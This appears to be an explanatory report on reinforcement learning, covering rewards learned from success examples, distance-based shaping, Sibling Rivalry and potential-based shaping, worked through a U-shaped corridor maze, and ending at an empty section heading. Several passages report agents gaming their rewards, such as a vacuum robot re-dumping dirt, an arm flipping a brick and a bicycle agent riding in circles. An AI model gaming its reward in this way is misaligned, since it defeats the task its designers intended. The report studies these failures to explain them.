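# Learning Rewards from Examples of Success in Reinforcement Learning, and Why Reward Shaping Is Hard

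## Rewards, exploration and tasks defined by examples of success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number assigned to what the agent does, and it defines the task. In a video game, the reward can be the score. A robot that has to open a door or fold a cloth has no score, so somebody must write a formula that computes a reward from its sensor readings.

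Reward functions are hard to write by hand. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists equipment that earlier robot projects installed just to compute a reward, such as thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to measure the state of a door. A new task needs new equipment. The formula may also reward the wrong thing. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner robot is rewarded for picking up dirt and can collect more reward by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

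An alternative is to show the agent what the finished task looks like. The user collects success examples, which are states or images in which the task is complete, and an algorithm derives the reward from them. The examples do not show how to reach those states.

### The basic terms

At each time step, the environment is in some state $s$, such as the positions of a robot arm and the objects around it. The agent chooses an action $a$ according to its policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward $r$. An episode is one run from a starting state to an end state or a time limit.

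Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the return from time $t$ as the sum of the rewards still to come, each shrunk according to how far off it lies:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts. With $\gamma = 1$ and no time limit, a long route to a reward gives the same return as a short one. With $\gamma$ just below 1, the shorter route gives a higher return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. The value function $V_\pi(s)$ is the agent's average return from state $s$ onwards if it follows policy $\pi$.

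A sparse reward is zero until the task is complete. A shaped reward adds graded feedback along the way, such as a small reward for each centimetre a gripper moves towards a cup. Sparse rewards are easy to state correctly but hard to learn from, because the agent must first succeed by chance. Exploration means trying actions whose consequences are still unknown. The simplest method is to act at random some of the time. Another is the exploration bonus, an extra reward for visiting states the agent has rarely visited.

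Learning algorithms also differ in the experience they can use. An on-policy algorithm learns from actions chosen by the current policy, while an off-policy algorithm can learn from actions from any source, including older versions of the policy. Off-policy algorithms usually store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random batches drawn from it, so they can use each step many times. This saves a lot of time on a physical robot, which must carry out every step in real time.

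The last tool comes from ordinary machine learning. A binary classifier is a model $g(s)$ that takes a state and returns a probability, here the probability that the state counts as success. Its training data are states with a label $y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one state is

$$-\,y \log g(s) - (1-y)\log\bigl(1-g(s)\bigr).$$

For a true success, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and an output of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the total loss, and training corrects them most strongly.

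### A corridor of nine cells

A small maze illustrates these terms. Its nine open cells form a U lying on its side: (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0), (3,1), (3,2), (2,2), (1,2), (0,2). The agent starts at S, (0,0), and the goal G is at (0,2). Each # marks a wall.

```
y=2   G  .  .  .
y=1   #  #  #  .
y=0   S  .  .  .
      0  1  2  3   = x
```

The goal is 2 units from the start in a straight line, but the shortest path around the walls takes 8 moves. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. It receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move.

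If the agent picks each of the four directions with equal probability, the chance that its first eight moves are all correct is 1 in $4^8$, or 1 in 65,536. Given unlimited time, it always reaches the goal, after 144 moves on average, which is eighteen times the length of the shortest route. If each episode stops after 20 moves, only about 1.6 per cent of episodes reach the goal, or one in 63. Even in a maze like this one, with no wrong turnings, the average number of moves grows quickly with length. A corridor that takes $n$ moves to walk takes $2n(n+1)$ random moves on average, so one ten times as long, at 80 moves, needs nearly 13,000.

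The agent learns nothing about which way to go until its first success. Many algorithms estimate the value of a move as the reward it brought plus the discounted value of the cell it led to, so every estimate stays at zero as long as both are zero. Murphy works through the same process on a line of three cells with $\gamma = 0.9$. The first success gives a value of 1 to the final move only. In the next episode the move before it receives 0.9, and the cell before that gets a value only in a later episode. Once learning has finished in the U-shaped corridor, the best policy has a value of 1 at (1,2), next to the goal, 0.9 at (2,2), and so on back to about 0.48 at the start. These values rise at every step along the true route, which gives the agent the guidance it lacked when it began.

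### The problem without a reward function

The formal version starts from a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. Its parts are a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, a distribution of starting states, a discount factor and a reward function. Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *MURAL*, remove the reward function and put in its place a set of success examples. A variable $e_t$ equals 1 if the task is complete at time $t$ and 0 if it is not, and the examples are samples from

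$$p(s_t \mid e_t = 1),$$

the distribution of states given success.

In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) define the agent's objective as the probability of being in a successful state at a random future moment. The moment is $\Delta$ steps away with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^{\Delta}$, so near moments are likelier than distant ones. Maximising this objective is equivalent to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward $p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t)$, the probability that the current state counts as success. A probability suits this setting better than a yes-or-no reward because the agent may never know for certain whether it has succeeded. As Fu and colleagues point out, a cleaning robot gets no external signal that the room is clean and has to judge from what it observes.

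The difficulty is that the examples supply a different probability. They show how common a state is among successes, while the reward needs the chance of success given the state. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p(e_t = 1 \mid s_t) = \frac{p_U(s_t \mid e_t = 1)\; p_U(e_t = 1)}{p_U(s_t)}$$

The subscript $U$ refers to the user who collected the examples, and $p_U(s_t)$ is how often that user visited the state, whether or not they succeeded. The examples leave out this frequency. If a user visits state A ten times and state B a hundred times, with five successes in each, the example set contains five of each and gives no reason to prefer either, although the user succeeded on half the visits to A and one in twenty visits to B.

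Every method that learns from success examples must therefore assume something about how the user collected them. The common assumption is that the user visited each state as often as it appears in the agent's own experience. Eysenbach and colleagues note that earlier work, including that of Fu and colleagues, made this assumption without stating it. They also give an example of how it can fail. A person tidying a room tends to put things on a shelf at eye level, while a robot spends most of its time near the bottom shelf. High shelves are then common among the examples and rare in the robot's experience, so the formula gives them a higher value, even though they may be much harder for the robot to reach. Their alternative is to plan for the worst possible $p_U(s_t)$, which favours a policy that reaches many of the examples over one that reaches only the easiest. In their experiments, the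 method built on the common assumption worked even in some cases that violated it. The ambiguity also matters less when the state alone shows whether the task is done, as in the corridor, where the agent either stands on (0,2) or does not.

### What other kinds of supervision ask of the user

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) groups the ways of learning a reward from people into demonstrations, goals and preferences. Success examples are closest to goals, but they differ from all three in what they require.

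| Supervision | What the user supplies | What the user must know |
|---|---|---|
| Full demonstrations | Complete runs of the task, usually states and actions | How to do the task by means the agent also has |
| A single goal state | One state or image | What one finished arrangement looks like |
| Preference comparisons | Choices between pairs of short clips of the agent | Which of two pieces of behaviour is better |
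| Success examples | A set of states or images | What counts as finished, in its different forms |

Demonstrations contain the most information and take the most work to make. To give one, a person often has to push the robot's arm through the motion by hand or steer it remotely. Singh and colleagues object that this defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let the robot discover the method. A success example shows only the outcome, so a person can produce it in a way the robot couldn't copy. Eysenbach and colleagues mention a user with two arms who arranges the scene for a robot with one, or who finds suitable pictures on the internet. But the agent then has to search for the method itself. In the corridor, a demonstration lists all eight moves, while the success example gives only the cell (0,2).

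With preference comparisons, the user only has to recognise better behaviour. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long. The person chose one, called them equally good, or declined to compare them. A network predicted the rewards in each clip, and the two totals were converted into a probability that the person would prefer the first. The network was then trained on the answers with cross-entropy loss, as a classifier would be. An answer took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand answers, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. *PAWS* (2026), which presents a newer method of preference learning, also uses short segments of fixed length, because people find it hard to give reliable preferences over long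 stretches of behaviour.

Singh and colleagues argue that preferences between clips are hard to give at the start of training, when all the clips may be equally bad. A photograph of the finished task avoids this problem because it does not depend on how well the agent is doing. But preferences can cover tasks that no photograph could define. Christiano and colleagues used them to train a simulated robot to do a backflip, which a photograph could not define because a robot that has landed looks the same as one that never left the ground.

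The bookshelf task that Singh and colleagues gave a real robot arm shows most clearly how a set of examples differs from a single goal image. The arm starts from a random position, holding a book, and has to insert it into any of several empty slots on a shelf. A goal image can show the book in only one slot, so a robot that tries to match the image has to carry the book there even when it starts beside another slot. The researchers supplied 80 success examples with the book in different slots, so the examples all showed the book in place on the shelf but did not single out one slot. The trained robot usually chose the nearest slot.

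Eysenbach and colleagues built a simulated task in which no stored image could serve as a target. The robot has to reach for an object whose size changes from one episode to the next. Since it cannot alter the size, it may be unable to reproduce any of the scenes in its examples, and it can succeed only if it has learned what they have in common. The people collecting examples therefore need to vary them, because eighty photographs of a book in the left-hand slot would be little more useful than one.

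A single goal state conveniently provides an obvious shaped reward, the remaining distance to the goal, which Yu and colleagues describe as a common remedy for sparse rewards. In the corridor, however, that distance is measured in a straight line through the wall.

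## Why distance to the goal makes a poor reward

Straight-line distance takes almost no extra work to use as a reward. A designer who counts a task as complete when the agent comes within a few centimetres of the goal already has a way to measure that distance, and can use it to reward the agent at every step. On open ground this helps, since every step towards the goal brings a higher reward. In the U-shaped corridor, the agent may fail to find the best policy, or the best policy may no longer lead to the goal.

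### The corridor with a distance reward

Suppose the reward for each move is minus the straight-line distance from the cell the agent enters to the goal. The start is 2 away from the goal. Along the correct route, the distances after each move are 2.24, 2.83, 3.61, 3.16, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the episode ends at the goal.

With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that stays at the start by pushing against the wall receives −2 on every move, which gives a return of −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20. Walking straight to the goal returns

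$$-(2.24 + 0.9\cdot 2.83 + 0.9^2\cdot 3.61 + 0.9^3\cdot 3.16 + 0.9^4\cdot 3 + 0.9^5\cdot 2 + 0.9^6\cdot 1) \approx -13.7,$$

so walking to the goal is still the best policy. The agent has little chance of discovering this. Each of its first three moves brings a lower reward than the one before, and it must make seven correct moves before it enters a cell that is closer to the goal than the start. Even when it arrives, its total of −13.7 is worse than the −11.4 of an agent that has stood still for the same eight moves. The walk pays off only from the eleventh move, because the penalties have stopped for the agent that arrived and continue for the one that stayed.

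An algorithm that improves its policy in small steps will probably never get that far. A trip to (1,0) and back earns 0.24 less reward than standing still, and a trip to the far corner at (3,0) and back earns about 3.0 less. Standing still is a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would do better. The agent therefore learns to stay where it is, whereas with the sparse reward it at least wandered at random until it happened to succeed.

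At a discount factor of 0.8, standing still returns −10 and walking to the goal returns −10.6, so an agent that learned the best policy would never leave the start. Standing still becomes the better choice when the discount factor falls below about 0.82. The best policy also depends on where the agent begins. From (1,0) it should go back to the start, but from (2,0) it should walk on to the goal, because walking on returns −9.5 and going back returns −10.2.

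Even without discounting, a tight time limit can make standing still score better than walking to the goal. In an episode of eight moves, just long enough to reach the goal, standing still gives a total reward of −16 and walking gives −17.8. With nine moves, standing still gives −18, so walking to the goal is slightly better.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the behaviour the designer wants still has the highest return, so the agent needs a better way of searching. At 0.8 it no longer does, so better searching makes no difference and the designer has to change the reward or the discount factor.

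### Sibling Rivalry

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) proposed Sibling Rivalry, a method for escaping such local optima. In most of their experiments, the agent receives a single, undiscounted reward at the end of each episode. The reward is 1 if the final state is within a set distance $\delta$ of the goal, and otherwise it is the negative of the remaining distance. No other final state can then earn a higher reward than the goal, so the best policy stays the same. But the local optimum remains. In the corridor, the agent would have to end an episode at (1,2), seven moves from the start, to do better than if it had never moved.

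Their first example is a bent circular track on which the agent takes five steps. From its starting position, the agent can lower its straight-line distance to the goal by moving to a spot from which the track leads away again. With the plain distance reward, nearly all episodes soon ended at that spot. The researchers then marked the spot as an "anti-goal" $\bar g$, a state to avoid, and the agent quickly learned to reach the goal. Reaching the goal $g$ still brought a reward of 1. With $d$ for distance, an episode that ended in any other state $s$ now brought

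$$r'(s) = -\max\bigl(0,\; d(s,g) - d(s,\bar g)\bigr).$$

The agent still loses reward for ending far from the goal, but it regains some of it for ending far from the anti-goal. The maximum in the formula keeps this reward at or below zero, so that only the goal itself brings a positive reward. In the corridor, an anti-goal at the start has this effect:

| Cell where the episode ends | Plain distance reward | Reward with an anti-goal at (0,0) |
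|---|---|---|
| (0,0), the start | −2 | −2 |
| (1,0) | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| (2,0) | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| (3,0) | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| (3,1) | −3.16 | 0 |
| (3,2) | −3 | 0 |
| (2,2) | −2 | 0 |
| (1,2) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,2), the goal | 1 | 1 |

Each of the first four moves now raises the reward, whereas the first three lowered the plain distance reward. The reward then stays flat until the goal, so the agent needs some other incentive to go the rest of the way. Permanently fixing the anti-goal at (3,1) would not solve the problem, because ending at the start would then earn a reward of 0 again. Trott and colleagues warn that a fixed anti-goal can create new local optima, and in a harder task nobody knows in advance where to put it.

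Sibling Rivalry therefore takes the anti-goals from the agent's own behaviour. One round of training works as follows:

1. Run the current policy twice, from the same start and towards the same goal.
2. Compute the reward of each run with the formula above, using the final state of the other run as the anti-goal.
3. Keep the run that ended farther from the goal. Keep the closer run only if it reached the goal, or if the two runs ended within a distance $\epsilon$ of each other.
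4. Update the policy from the runs that remain.

The method discards the run that ends closer to the goal because that run shows where the plain distance reward is pulling the policy, which early in training is usually the local optimum. The formula alone does not remove this pull. Both runs gain the same amount for the distance between their end points, so the closer run always scores at least as high as its sibling. Discarding it keeps the agent from imitating it. Later in training, when both runs reach the goal, both receive a reward of 1, and the method becomes ordinary learning from the sparse reward.

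Trott and colleagues tested Sibling Rivalry in a maze of 10 by 10 squares with exactly one path between any two of them. The agent knew its own coordinates and those of the goal but could not see the walls, and it had 50 steps. With the plain distance reward, it never reached the goal in five training runs and always ended up in the same corridor at the top of the maze. With hindsight relabelling, which treats a state the agent reached as if it had been the goal, it solved the maze in one run of five. With a curiosity bonus for surprising outcomes, it rarely reached the goal. With Sibling Rivalry, it reached the goal in all five runs.

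The second maze was U-shaped, like the corridor, and the agent was a simulated four-legged robot called the ant. One policy chose a nearby target every 20 steps and another moved the legs to reach it. The plain distance reward again failed in all five runs, while Sibling Rivalry succeeded in all five. Curiosity found the goal in two runs and hindsight relabelling in three, although it never became reliable. Five runs per method is a small sample, but the difference between Sibling Rivalry and the plain distance reward is clear.

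Distance can also mislead an agent when there is no wall in the way. In another test, the agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid and switched cells on or off to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong cells. Early in training, the agent switched cells more or less at random, which usually made the picture worse, so it learned to stop switching them. In a building task in the game Minecraft, an agent with the same kind of reward stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes. Sibling Rivalry overcame the problem in both tasks. No single method was best on every task, however, as hindsight relabelling also learned the picture task quickly.

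The method has limitations. The user has to choose $\epsilon$, and in U-shaped mazes the range of values that worked shrank as the arms of the U grew longer. If $\epsilon$ is too large, the agent gets stuck as before, and if it is too small, the agent explores too much and progresses slowly towards the goal. The method also requires complete episodes between updates and an on-policy algorithm, which is a drawback on real robots. The experimenter must also be able to run two episodes towards the same goal from the same start. The starting points don't have to match exactly, and the agent learned the 10-by-10 maze even faster when they differed slightly.

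Sibling Rivalry has a more basic problem with tasks defined by success examples, because it needs one known goal and a meaningful distance to it. A set of photographs of books on shelves provides neither. The report later covers methods that learn a distance from experience.

### What robot tasks add

An agent in a maze knows its coordinates, but a robot's cameras and sensors give it only partial information about the objects around it. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that an image can show an object's shape but leave its mass, friction or contact with the gripper uncertain. The robot has to estimate where objects are, and even a good estimate does not show how far the task has progressed. For example, the gripper may have closed without securing a cup, or the cup may be in the right place but still dirty.

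This difficulty is easy to miss in simulation, where the position of every object is available. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Their program received the positions of both bricks and the distances between the bricks and the fingertips. When they left out the distances, learning took two to three times as much experience. They note that a real robot would need extra equipment to find the bricks.

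Stacking also has stages, and no single distance covers all of them. At first the important distance is the one between the gripper and the loose brick. Once the arm holds the brick, what counts is the distance between that brick and the other one. Popov and colleagues wrote a reward with a part for each stage:

| Stage | Condition or measurement | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fingertips in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
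| Grasp | First brick at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Stack | First brick on top of the second | 1 |
| Approach to the brick | Closeness of the fingertips to the first brick | Rises from 0 to 0.125 |
| Approach to the stack | Closeness of the held brick to its final position | Rises from 0.25 to 0.5 |

They then tested which of these rewards the arm needed. With only the reward for stacking, it learned nothing. With an added reward for grasping, it learned to grasp, but very slowly. With a reward for reaching as well, it learned to grasp much sooner but still never stacked. It learned the whole task from the ordinary starting position only with the complete set, including the two smoothly rising terms. So distance helped here, but only after the designers had divided the task into stages in which getting closer was progress.

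Every extra term also needs a weight. *CycleRL* (2026), which describes a learned controller for a bicycle, combines a constant reward for staying upright with rewards for matching a target speed and a target heading. If staying upright brings in most of the reward, the agent can learn to stand still, just as the agent in the corridor learned not to leave the start. *CycleRL* therefore gives the speed and heading terms larger weights than the term for staying upright.

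### Rewards that agents gamed

Popov and colleagues designed their reward carefully, but it still led to several unexpected behaviors. In one version, the arm learned to grip the brick in a way that earned the reach and grasp rewards but made stacking impossible. In another, the program measured the grasp reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over instead of lifting it.

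A third arm picked up the brick and kept holding it, because the grasping reward would stop before the stacking reward began. This can be sensible early in training. In the table, holding the brick earns 0.25 per step and a finished stack earns 1 per step. If dropping the brick earns nothing for the rest of the episode, attempting to stack earns more on average than holding only if it succeeds more than one time in four. An arm that has never stacked anything succeeds far less often than that, and it cannot improve without attempting to stack.

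*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes a much older case, in which an agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In the first experiments, the agent received a reward for riding towards the goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained, each lap of a circle with a 20-metre radius earns the reward for roughly 40 metres of progress, with no penalty for riding back.

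The corridor agent would do much the same. Suppose it receives a reward for each unit by which a move shortens the distance, nothing for a move that lengthens it, and an extra 1 for reaching the goal. At (1,2), next to the goal, entering the goal earns 2. Repeatedly stepping back to (2,2) and returning earns 1 on every second move, which adds up to about 4.7 at a discount factor of 0.9. The agent will therefore walk back and forth beside the goal and never enter it. Rewards that aren't based on distance can cause the same problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a racing game in which the agent received rewards for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never completed the lap.

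One remedy is to reward progress only once. Mirowski, Grimes and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map*, trained an agent to find its way through Google Street View images of London, Paris and New York. A goal counted as reached when the agent came within 100 metres of it. Within 200 metres, the agent received a shaped reward that grew as it got closer. To stop the agent from repeatedly collecting this reward near the goal, they gave it only once at each location, and only when the agent was getting closer.

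They also gave the shaped reward only on this short final stretch, although a larger radius made the task easier to learn. They worried that over long distances the agent would follow the rising reward and never learn to read the description of the goal. Instead of enlarging the radius, they began training with goals within 500 metres and gradually extended the range to 5 kilometres.

Another remedy is to penalize the agent for moving away by as much as it is rewarded for moving closer, with a correction for discounting. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) traced some well-known shaping failures to rewards that lack this structure. The next section explains the structure.

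### How experts write rewards

The examples so far are anecdotes, and researchers may be more likely to report a funny failure than a reward that worked on the first try. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) is a more systematic study of how people design rewards. In its survey of 24 reinforcement learning experts, 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

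The test task is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. At every step the agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it can eat only when it is not thirsty. The aim is to avoid hunger for as many of the 200 steps in an episode as possible. A reward function for this task consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

The researchers trained agents with 5,196 such functions and ranked the functions by how well the agents did at the real aim. They changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the functions again. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate, which sets how far each new experience moves the agent's estimates, gave a correlation of 0.11. Across different learning algorithms, with a smaller set of 107 functions, the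 correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25.

The same reward function could be good at one discount factor and useless at another. One function led to 87,000 to 102,000 steps without hunger over all of training at a discount factor of 0.8, but only 5,000 to 20,000 at 0.99. In the corridor, the lower discount factor was the harmful one. A designer who tests rewards with a single algorithm and a single discount factor therefore learns how well that combination works, but little about the reward itself.

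Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to solve the task. They could choose the four numbers that defined the reward, as well as the algorithm and its settings. All the algorithms on offer could learn from the sparse reward, yet 97 per cent of the participants used a shaped one. The highest-scoring policy was the right one for 83 per cent of the final reward functions when food and water were close together, but for only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners. More than half of the experts had therefore written a reward that would mislead even a perfect learner in some layouts.

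The main cause was that, in 83 per cent of the sessions, the participant ranked the four situations from best to worst and gave each a number to match. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, even though the order looks reasonable. Drinking earns 0.3 at every step, while walking to the food risks being both hungry and thirsty, at −1 per step. Only 30 per cent of the participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. A distance reward likewise scores each state by how good it looks and leaves out what the agent must pass through to reach a better one.

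The study also found that 15 of 22 experts had overfitted their reward, meaning they had tried and dropped a function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This result is weaker than the others because the researchers tested the functions with their own versions of the algorithms, not with the settings the experts had chosen. They also treated a difference of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 training episodes as enough, which is only four steps per episode. Some cases were still extreme. One participant dropped a function that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms and submitted one that scored about 1,000. All of these findings come from a single small grid, and the results could be better or worse for a robot task with a dozen reward terms.

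### The case for writing rewards by hand

Most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has nevertheless relied on simple shaped rewards with no guarantee that they preserve the best policy, according to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a humanoid robot learning to run. Once Popov and colleagues had found the right reward terms, for example, the arm learned the whole task in under 10 million time steps, or less than 10 hours on 16 robots. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5 per cent of 1,000 trials.

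Such designers know the task. In the corridor, someone who knows the map can replace the straight-line distance with the number of moves left. Every correct move then raises the reward, and both problems disappear. Even at a discount factor of 0.8, walking to the goal gives a return of about −19, compared with −40 for standing still. But the designer has to know the route to write this reward, and finding the route is most of the problem in a maze. Running and balancing tasks may have no such detour, and measures like speed and heading are easy to obtain and close to what the designer wants.

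Knowledge of the task can also go into the choice of starting points rather than the reward. Popov and colleagues repeated their experiment with episodes that began at random points along the path of a controller that could already do the task, so some episodes started with the brick almost in place. The arm now learned from the sparse reward alone in every training run, within 1 million time steps. That takes less than an hour on 16 robots, and nobody had to write or debug a shaped reward. However, the method needs a working controller or a human demonstrator to produce the starting points.

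Since 2023, language models have written some reward functions. In a system called Eureka, released that year, a language model received the code of a simulated environment and a task description, and wrote several candidate reward functions in code. The system trained a policy with each one. The model then used the training statistics to revise the best candidate, and the process repeated. This is the same trial and error that the surveyed experts used, but faster and with more candidates.

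Automating reward design saves a lot of human time, but the results of Booth and colleagues apply to it too. They note that automated methods usually choose a reward first and tune the rest of the learning system afterwards. They suggest searching for both together, since the best reward for one algorithm may not be the best for another. The search also needs a reliable measure of success to compare candidates. A simulator can provide one, because its state shows whether the brick is on the stack. A robot that has only a camera and a few photographs of the finished task must first learn to recognise success.

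## What reward shaping can and cannot guarantee

Reward shaping trains an agent on a different reward from the one the designer uses to judge it. The shaping is safe if every policy that is best under the shaped reward is also best for the original task. Ng and colleagues proved that one simple form of shaping is safe in every environment. Safe shaping may still not help, however. In the U-shaped corridor, for example, the straight-line distance remains a poor guide even when used in this form.

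### The theorem

The designer chooses a potential function $\Phi(s)$, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from $s$ to $s'$, the agent receives the task reward plus

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The theorem states that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards along a run. The first move contributes $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and the second contributes $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ cancels. The same happens at every later step, and after $N$ moves only the two ends remain:

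$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the run never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero and the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same and a nearly optimal policy remains nearly optimal.

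The agent in the previous section that paced back and forth beside the goal would no longer gain by pacing. Let the potential be minus the straight-line distance to the goal, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward of 1 for entering the goal. Stepping back from (1,2) to (2,2) earns −0.8, and returning earns 1.1. With discounting, the loop is worth 0.19, the same as standing still for two moves. Pacing forever returns 1, which is less than the return of 2 for entering the goal.

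Ng and colleagues also proved that if the designer knows nothing about how the environment works, no bonus computed from single moves is certain to be safe unless it comes from a potential. Other bonuses can be safe when the designer knows more about the environment. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that readers sometimes wrongly take the result to mean that every useful bonus must come from a potential.

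In *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026) introduce a bonus that is high for states and actions that are more common in the agent's past successful episodes than in its failed ones. They prove that it preserves the best policy if the same action in the same state always has the same result, because a state and action that led to success once can then do so again. If outcomes are partly random, a bad action can earn a bonus from a single lucky success. The bonus still sped up learning on real robots, whose movements are never perfectly repeatable.

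Exploration bonuses are usually not potential-based either, and they can change which policy is best. Bahrpeyma describes one fix, which subtracts each bonus before the episode ends. In small grid worlds with sparse rewards, agents with uncorrected bonuses settled on inferior policies.

### Terminal states and changing potentials

When an episode ends after $N$ moves, the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$ remains and depends on where the agent finished, and therefore on what it did. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, entering the first gives a shaped reward of $1000\gamma$ and entering the second gives $100 + 10\gamma$. Whenever $\gamma$ is above about 0.1, the agent will choose the first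 state, even though the second has the higher original reward.

Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero fixes this. In the corridor, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is already zero there. But if the designer lowered every potential by 2, including the goal's, the agent would do better never to finish, because entering the goal would bring a reward of 1 and a discounted potential of −1.8. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward on the final move, but this does not work, because the states just before the end can also have misleading potentials.

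The rule also applies when a time limit cuts an episode short. Suppose the corridor agent stays at the start for eight moves and the episode then ends. It should earn 0.2 on each of the first seven moves and 2 on the last, when the potential rises from −2 to zero. The discounted total is 2, the same as if it had stayed forever. The start state keeps its usual potential of −2 whenever the episode continues.

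The guarantee also holds if the potential changes during training, provided that each step uses the potential from when the agent left one state and the potential from when it reached the next. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this result to keep improving its potential throughout training. Bahrpeyma cautions that the guarantee no longer applies directly to the original task if the potential depends on the agent's own value estimates or stored experience.

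Replay buffers cause a related problem when the potential changes during training. If the program recalculates the potential of the second state in a stored step but keeps the old value for the first, the terms no longer cancel. Recalculating both restores the potential-based form, but the agent's reward then changes with every update to the potential, and the theorem does not cover how well the agent learns from a changing reward.

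### Two potentials in the corridor

The table gives the total reward for each move in the corridor, including the 1 for entering the goal. The second column uses minus the straight-line distance as the potential. The third uses the optimal value function, which rises from 0.48 at the start to 1 next to the goal and is 0 at the goal.

| Move | Potential = minus distance | Potential = optimal value |
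|---|---|---|
| Stay at (0,0) | 0.20 | −0.05 |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | −0.01 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (2,0) | −0.31 | 0 |
| (2,0) to (3,0) | −0.42 | 0 |
| (3,0) to (3,1) | 0.76 | 0 |
| (3,1) to (3,2) | 0.46 | 0 |
| (3,2) to (2,2) | 1.20 | 0 |
| (2,2) to (1,2) | 1.10 | 0 |
| (1,2) to the goal | 2.00 | 0 |

With the distance potential, staying at the start forever returns $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. Walking to the goal also earns exactly 2 from shaping, plus the discounted goal reward of $0.9^7$, or about 0.48. Shaping therefore doesn't change the best policy. This also holds at a discount factor of 0.8, where the raw distance reward made standing still better.

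But an agent that compares the first few rewards will still prefer the wall to the route. After three correct moves, an agent following the route has a discounted total of −0.63, while one that has stayed put has 0.54. The totals are equal after six moves, when the moving agent is again 2 units from the goal, and its total is higher after the seventh. With the raw distance reward, this took until the eleventh. The agent still has to find most of the route without guidance from the reward.

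If the potential is the optimal value function, the agent only needs to look one move ahead. Every correct move earns 0, and every other move earns less. The final move also earns 0, because the goal reward of 1 cancels the drop in potential from 1 to 0. Ng and colleagues therefore suggested approximating this function. But anyone who knows the function and where each move leads can already work out the best move in each cell, so the ideal potential is almost a solution to the task.

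A rough approximation can be enough when there are no obstacles. Ng and colleagues tested an open grid in which each move succeeded 80 per cent of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of moves left to the goal as the number of rows and columns still to cross, divided by 0.8. The agent learned faster with a potential based on this estimate, and also with a potential half as large. In the corridor, the same estimate would mislead the agent because it ignores the wall.

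### Potentials as initial values

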